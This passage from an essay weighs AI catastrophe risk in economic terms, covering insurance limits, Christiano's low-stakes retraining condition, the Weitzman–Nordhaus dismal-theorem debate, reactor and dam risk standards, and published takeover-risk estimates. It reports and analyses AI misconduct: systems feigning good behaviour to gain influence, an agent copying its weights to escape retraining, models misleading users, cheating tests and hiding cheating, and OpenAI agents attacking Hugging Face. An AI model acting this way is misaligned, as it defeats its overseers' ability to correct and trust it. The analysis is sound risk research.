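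Some developers have considered insuring themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company's risks. A captive can set money aside in advance, but it adds no outside capital unless it buys reinsurance. An employer whose insurer excludes AI is in an even weaker position, because it must cover its own AI losses without pooling them with other companies' losses, usually with much less capital than the insurer that declined the risk.

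Under a scheme with $500 million of private cover and a $20 billion pool, a $100 billion catastrophe would leave $79.5 billion for taxpayers or victims to bear. Spread over about 330 million Americans, that is roughly $240 each, which a government could reasonably treat as bearable. But Trout and colleagues warn that the same catastrophe could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers suddenly withdrew cover and businesses stopped investing. A $3 trillion loss would be about $9,000 per American, and a guarantee that paid only for direct damage would leave nearly all of it uncompensated.

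A cap also weakens the developer's incentive to prevent the harm. Suppose a developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing the $100 billion catastrophe, and a precaution costing $50 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution would save society $500 million a year on average. If the developer's own share of the damage, including the first layer and its charge for the pool, is $4.5 billion, the precaution would save it only $22.5 million a year, so it has no financial reason to pay for it.

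Insurers can correct some of this by refusing to cover careless customers. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants governments to make liability insurance compulsory for AI developers partly for this reason. But Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found, in a study summarised by CSIS, that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and seldom enforced good security. An insurer that pays at most $50 million also gains nothing from preventing damage beyond that amount, unless the same precaution makes smaller losses less likely.

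All of these arrangements work only if somebody can still pay after the loss and money can make up for it. Bloomberg Law's article for companies reviewing their policies says that insurance may become largely irrelevant if AI causes harm on a civilisational scale.

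## Irreversible harm with no ceiling

If AI systems took control from governments or killed much of the population, few people or institutions might remain to pay for the loss or repair the damage. The whole society would be ruined and, unlike a failed company, would have no competitor to take its place.

### When average behaviour is enough

In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described when people can safely learn from an AI system's mistakes. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so people need to care only about the system's average behaviour over a long period. The developer can then keep collecting data and retraining the system, which will change its behaviour before anything irreversible happens.

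Christiano compares the system with a perfectly aligned one of similar ability. In a low-stakes situation, retraining should keep the total shortfall in value to the order of:

b × k × √T

Here b is the most that one decision can change the expected outcome, k is the number of decisions the system makes before the developer can retrain it on the results of the current one, and T is the total number of decisions. "Of the order of" means the formula leaves out a constant factor, which the following example takes to be 1.

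Suppose a system approves refunds, its worst single mistake costs $10, and it makes 100 decisions before retraining takes effect. After a million decisions the shortfall is $10 × 100 × 1,000, or $1 million, which is $1 per decision. After 100 million decisions the shortfall is $10 million, or 10 cents per decision. The average falls because the system adapts after doing badly for a while whenever conditions change.

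If one decision could cost $10 billion, the shortfall after a million decisions could reach $1,000 trillion. That is several times the world's yearly output, so the formula would guarantee nothing. The condition therefore requires b × k, the damage possible before retraining, to be small compared with everything at stake.

Running many copies raises k. If 10,000 copies each make 100 decisions a day and retraining takes a week, they make 7 million decisions before the developer can correct them. Even at $10 per decision, b × k is $70 million.

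An action that does little immediate harm can also have a very large b, because b includes all later consequences. An agent that copies its own weights to an outside server may do its employer no harm that day. If the copies then escape retraining, b includes everything they go on to do.

Christiano could not prove the result for neural networks, although he expected something similar to hold. The argument also assumes that the developer can measure the true value of each decision. If each of 100 million decisions does $1 of harm that nobody measures, the harm totals $100 million, and retraining does not reduce it.

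He warned that small harms of this kind could still lead to disaster. Suppose safeguards split every large change to infrastructure or government into tiny steps over thousands of days. No single step would matter much, but society could still deteriorate gradually if people could not understand what the AI systems were doing.

### Correlated automation failure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how society could leave the low-stakes setting without noticing. As people delegate more work to AI, they eventually reach a point where they could not recover from what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together. By then, some of the systems may have learned to seek influence, and may have behaved well only because doing so earned them more of it. Once recovery is impossible, that incentive disappears and the systems may stop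 cooperating.

This is a common fault, in the sense used earlier, that is triggered when people can no longer respond, so it cannot appear while they are still in control.

One commenter objected that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they might police one another. All the world's leaders could launch coups tomorrow, but they almost certainly won't without a way to coordinate. Another commenter replied that many Chinese commanders became warlords in the early twentieth century without much coordination. Copies of one model may need even less coordination, since they are likely to respond to the same opportunity in the same way.

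The researcher Carl Shulman doubted that a partial failure would last. If AI systems were fairly well aligned, people would use them to repair the remaining faults, and if people had lost the power to make repairs, they would go on to lose nearly all control. On this view, there is little middle ground in which a society suffers from its mistakes and then recovers.

Delegating work to AI can also become impossible to undo. Christiano said on AXRP (2021), an AI safety research podcast, that once people have handed their work to 100 billion AI "employees", they have no other workforce to fall back on, and the systems could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. OpenAI was able to shut down its agents in July 2026 partly because it could still operate without them.

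### How an expected loss can become infinite

Expected loss is a useful guide only if it is finite. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved that uncertainty about extreme events can make the expected loss infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman measured a disaster's severity, x, by how far it reduces people's consumption. Each additional unit of x divides consumption by about 2.7. An extra dollar is worth more to poorer people. Under the formula economists usually use, with a common value for risk aversion, a dollar becomes 100 times as valuable when consumption falls to a tenth of its original level. The value of a dollar therefore grows exponentially with severity, as e^(2x).

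If x follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a known spread, extreme disasters are so improbable that they hardly affect the average. But people have to estimate the spread from limited experience, and the true spread may be larger than their estimate. Averaging over the possible spreads produces a Student-t distribution, which looks much like the bell curve in the middle but has a fat tail, where the probability falls only as a power of x, such as 1/x⁶.

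The table shows the probability of each disaster multiplied by its harm, leaving out constant factors. The probability is proportional to e^(−x²/2) for the thin tail and to 1/x⁶ for the fat one.

| Severity x | Consumption left | Value of an extra dollar | Contribution to the average, thin tail | Contribution to the average, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5% | 55 times normal | 7.4 | 0.85 |
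| 5 | 0.67% | 22,000 times | 0.08 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 485 million times | less than a trillionth | 485 |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ times | practically zero | 3.7 billion |

The contributions soon vanish with the thin tail but grow without limit with the fat tail, which makes the average infinite. More data makes the probability fall as a higher power of x, but an exponential eventually outgrows any power, so Weitzman's theorem holds for any finite number of observations.

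However, "eventually" can be a long way off. If the probability fell as 1/x¹⁰⁰⁰, the harm would not overtake it until consumption had been divided by a number with more than 1,800 digits, and everyone would have died long before consumption fell that far.

Weitzman avoided the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. The minimum depends on V, which measures how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of death. When V is 100, someone would give up about 1% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying that year. For a disaster that kills everyone with probability q, his formulas imply that people would pay this share of their consumption to remove the danger:

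Share = qV / (1 + qV)

With a probability of 0.5%, the share is 83% if V = 1,000 and 33% if V = 100, which is roughly the value that studies of individuals suggest. The average is now finite, but it depends heavily on V. Weitzman thought V should be much higher for the survival of civilisation than for one person's life, but nobody knows how much higher.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he explained that it needs two special assumptions: that harm becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero, and that the probability of such low consumption falls too slowly to offset this.

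A fat tail alone does not make the expected harm infinite. In a simplified version of his model, g is people's aversion to risk and m is how quickly the probability falls as consumption approaches zero. The expected harm is finite if m + 2 is greater than g. For example, it is finite when g is 2.5 and m is 1.5, but infinite when g is 3.5 and m is 1.

Nordhaus then looked at output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Declines of at least 15% over ten years were fairly common, at 11% of the sample, while declines of more than half made up 1.1%. The probability of worse disasters fell quickly enough that the theorem would hold only if g, the measure of risk aversion, were at least 4. Nordhaus considered that higher than people's normal aversion to risk, and Weitzman had used a value of 2.

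These were national disasters, and other countries could still trade with the victims and send aid, so they are weak evidence about a disaster that strikes every country at once, as a fault in a widely used AI model could. But Nordhaus's mathematical point is sound, and we don't need to assume that the harm from AI is infinite. An AI catastrophe could kill at most the 8 billion or so people now alive, though the loss would be larger if we also counted the people who would have lived later.

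The case against tolerating such losses holds even if the harm is finite, as long as it is very large. Suppose AI agents raise a society's consumption by 1% a year but have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone. With V = 100, the risk cancels the whole gain. The society would still have a 99% chance of avoiding that disaster for a century, so anyone checking its records would probably see only the gain.

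Nordhaus made a similar distinction using building rules near an earthquake fault. As planners consider rarer and rarer earthquakes, the safe distance for new houses might keep growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, without ever settling. He calls this strong tail dominance. If the distance eventually settles but rare earthquakes still change it a lot, he calls this weak tail dominance. Weak tail dominance is enough to make an average based on routine errors a poor guide to AI risk.

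Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied that cutting off the extreme tail removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on where one cuts. He also considered whether governments could wait to see how serious the problem was before correcting it. He thought this could work for pollutants that leave the air quickly, but about 35% of any carbon dioxide added to the atmosphere remains after 100 years, and about 20% after 1,000. His point is close to Christiano's condition, since waiting is safe only if people can correct the problem before the damage becomes too large.

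### Does mild misconduct lead to catastrophe?

Shah and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether an employer should tolerate a model that misleads people about 2% of the time. A defender of such models could argue that misleading people has little to do with a takeover, since an agent that overstates its progress is not trying to seize power. A takeover would require much more ambitious aims, the ability to pursue them against resistance, and probably cooperation among many agents.

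Minor cheating is weak evidence that a model would try to seize control if it could. Suppose 1% of models would try, and that all of them cheat on tests, but half of the other models do too. Finding that a model cheats then raises the probability that it would try to seize control from 1% to only about 2%.

But if catastrophe requires a different kind of failure, a low rate of minor misconduct is weak evidence of safety too. An employer that reduced cheating from 2% to 0.2% would learn little about the risk of a takeover. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) add that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, so the measured rate may fall while the danger grows.

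The attack on Hugging Face also makes the two kinds of failure look less separate. Christiano thinks it unfolded in nearly the same way as an attempted takeover would. The main differences, in his view, were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. One of the outside investigators thinks that within six months, agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company.

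No one knows whether agents would ever take those remaining steps. The aim of passing a test was enough to lead OpenAI's agents into the attack, but it is much less clear that such an aim would lead agents to fight a government.

### Why societies accept nuclear plants and dams

Societies already run reactors and dams that could kill thousands of people. If they accept a small risk of disaster from these, perhaps they should accept one from AI. Regulators have put numbers on the risks they consider acceptable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes how the commission, its predecessor and its advisory committee on reactor safety did so. For dams, the US Bureau of Reclamation uses a guideline of a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure per year, and a stricter one where a failure would kill many people.

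| Source of the figure | Event | Yearly chance per reactor or dam |
|---|---|---|
| NRC's predecessor, staff proposal, 1973 | Accident that exceeds set radiation doses | 1 in a million |
| Advisory committee, 1976 | Accident comparable to a mid-sized airliner crash | 1 in a million |
| Advisory committee, goal proposed in 1980 | Large-scale melting of reactor fuel | 1 in 10,000 |
| NRC, subsidiary goal | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 |
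| Bureau of Reclamation | Dam failure | 1 in 10,000 |

The NRC also proposed, for further study, a limit of 1 in a million for a large release of radioactive material, but its staff concluded that they could not develop the guideline as proposed (NRC, 1998). With about 100 reactors in the United States, the core damage goal allows roughly one core damage accident per century.

The advisory committee gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. An accident with 1,000 deaths therefore counts as about 4,000 separate deaths. The committee also proposed spending up to $5 million to prevent each early death. By that rule, removing a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing 8 billion people would justify spending up to $40 billion a year, or nearly $4 trillion with the extra weight.

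These precedents therefore support accepting a risk only after someone has shown that it is small. That is difficult even for reactors. Because of sabotage, earthquakes and simultaneous failures in several systems, the committee doubted that engineers could confidently show that the chance of fuel melting was much below 1 in 10,000. So it also wanted limits on how often radioactive material would escape if the fuel melted. If the containment building holds 99 times out of 100, a 1 in 10,000 chance of melting means a 1 in a million chance of a release.

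That multiplication is valid only if whatever melts the fuel does not also damage the building. AI developers also rely on layers of protection, and Dung and Mai (2025) point out that the layers' success depends on how correlated their failures are.

A reactor accident is also limited in ways that an AI takeover would not be. It harms one region, and people elsewhere can evacuate the survivors, shut down similar reactors and change the design. Even so, insurers cover reactors only because the Price-Anderson Act limits what they must pay.

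### Would tiny probabilities forbid everything?

Almost any new technology could conceivably cause a disaster. If an enormous harm outweighs every benefit, however improbable the harm is, almost no new technology should be built. Weitzman asked whether his principle would "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally.

Nordhaus gave the example of an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If extinction is infinitely bad, they should pay even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10 billion, or far smaller. He considered this unrealistic because societies tolerate a tiny probability of extinction when removing it would be ruinously expensive.

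A finite harm leads to no such demand. Suppose the world consumes $100 trillion a year. Removing a 1 in 10 billion chance of extinction in a given year is then worth about $1 million if V = 100 and about $10 million if V = 1,000, both far less than $10 trillion.

Dangers also differ in how well people understand them. Weitzman worried less about asteroids because astronomers know how often large ones strike, and less about genetically modified crops because countless natural mutations have never produced an unstoppable plant. Climate change worried him more because it had no comparable precedent. AI seems closer to climate change in this respect, although he mentioned "runaway computer systems" only in a list of other possible disasters and thought climate change more critical than any of them.

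A critic can object that most estimates of AI risk are little more than guesses. Weitzman answered this objection for climate change by arguing that ignoring a small, uncertain probability amounts to setting it at zero, which is also a guess. But his argument does not justify treating every imaginable danger as if it had a 1% chance. AI might also prevent disasters such as pandemics, and when the probabilities are extremely small, nobody can tell whether AI would prevent more disasters than it would cause.

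### What caution would cost

Refusing to use AI also does harm. If AI could speed up medical research, some people who die during a delay would otherwise have lived. These deaths are as irreversible as deaths caused by AI.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 6 million more deaths, or about 0.07% of the world's population. Counting only people now alive, the delay would reduce expected deaths overall if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. If AI could prevent every death, the threshold would be about 0.7 points.

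Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. If a year of extra care lowered the chance of extinction from 50% to 45%, the gain would be about seven times the higher threshold. But a takeover might leave many people alive, and then this calculation would overstate the gain.

The comparison depends mostly on whether the delay would reduce the risk. If one careful country stops and a careless one continues, people may lose the benefits without becoming safer. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano also saw risks in not using AI while other companies and countries use it. This is a good argument for agreements between countries, but a weaker one for giving agents more access than their work requires. A model that helps a doctor read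 scans can save lives without being able to alter its own training or control a power grid.

### Estimates of the danger

Christiano used to be more optimistic. In the discussion of his 2019 essay, he said his median expectation was that people would align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe. In September 2026 he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In the Hinton Lectures in November, he called the risk of a takeover within three years "high". He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals with nobody able to stop them, just as one person could not stop the US military.

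He told his audience that these figures, like any others, are subjective opinions because no quantitative model or comparable set of past events exists. His concern rests partly on how quickly AI is beginning to automate its own development. By November he gave sustained acceleration about a two-thirds chance, up from 50% two months earlier. He also said that three METR researchers had reached a similar conclusion after weeks with Anthropic's private data but could not publish the results, so outsiders cannot check some of the relevant evidence.

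Others have given much lower figures. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, forecasters with strong track records gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while specialists in AI risk gave 3%. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has said that AI is less likely than an asteroid to cause human extinction. Infobae reports a different criticism from the technology site Gizmodo, which noted that urgency helps some AI safety organisations raise money. Gizmodo also thought it would be cynical to consider only that.

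The next table converts these opinions to yearly probabilities, spreading the tournament forecasts evenly over the years to 2100. For LeCun's view, it uses Weitzman's figure of one very large asteroid impact in 100 million years. The last column shows how much it would be worth to eliminate each risk for one year, treating every risk as a risk of extinction, with V = 100 and world consumption of $100 trillion.

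| Estimate | Yearly chance | Compared with a one-in-a-million reactor limit | Value of removing the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September 2026 | 4% | 40,000 times as high | $80 trillion |
| AI specialists, 2022 | 1 in 2,600 | 390 times | $3.8 trillion |
| Successful forecasters, 2022 | 1 in 20,000 | 49 times | $480 billion |
| Risk from a very large asteroid | 1 in 100 million | one hundredth | $100 million |

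The first row overstates the value if people would survive a loss of control, and the tournament took place before four years of rapid progress. But someone can reject Christiano's estimate and still think the danger deserves more than routine management. Even the successful forecasters' estimate is 49 times the limit proposed for one reactor, and the harm would be vastly greater than that of a reactor accident. Someone who agrees with LeCun can reasonably spend much less on preventing a takeover and concentrate on outages, fraud and ordinary errors.

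These estimates concern AI as a whole, but some users add more to the danger than others. A shop that lets a model approve $10 refunds adds almost nothing, while a developer that lets thousands of agents help train their own successors could add a great deal.
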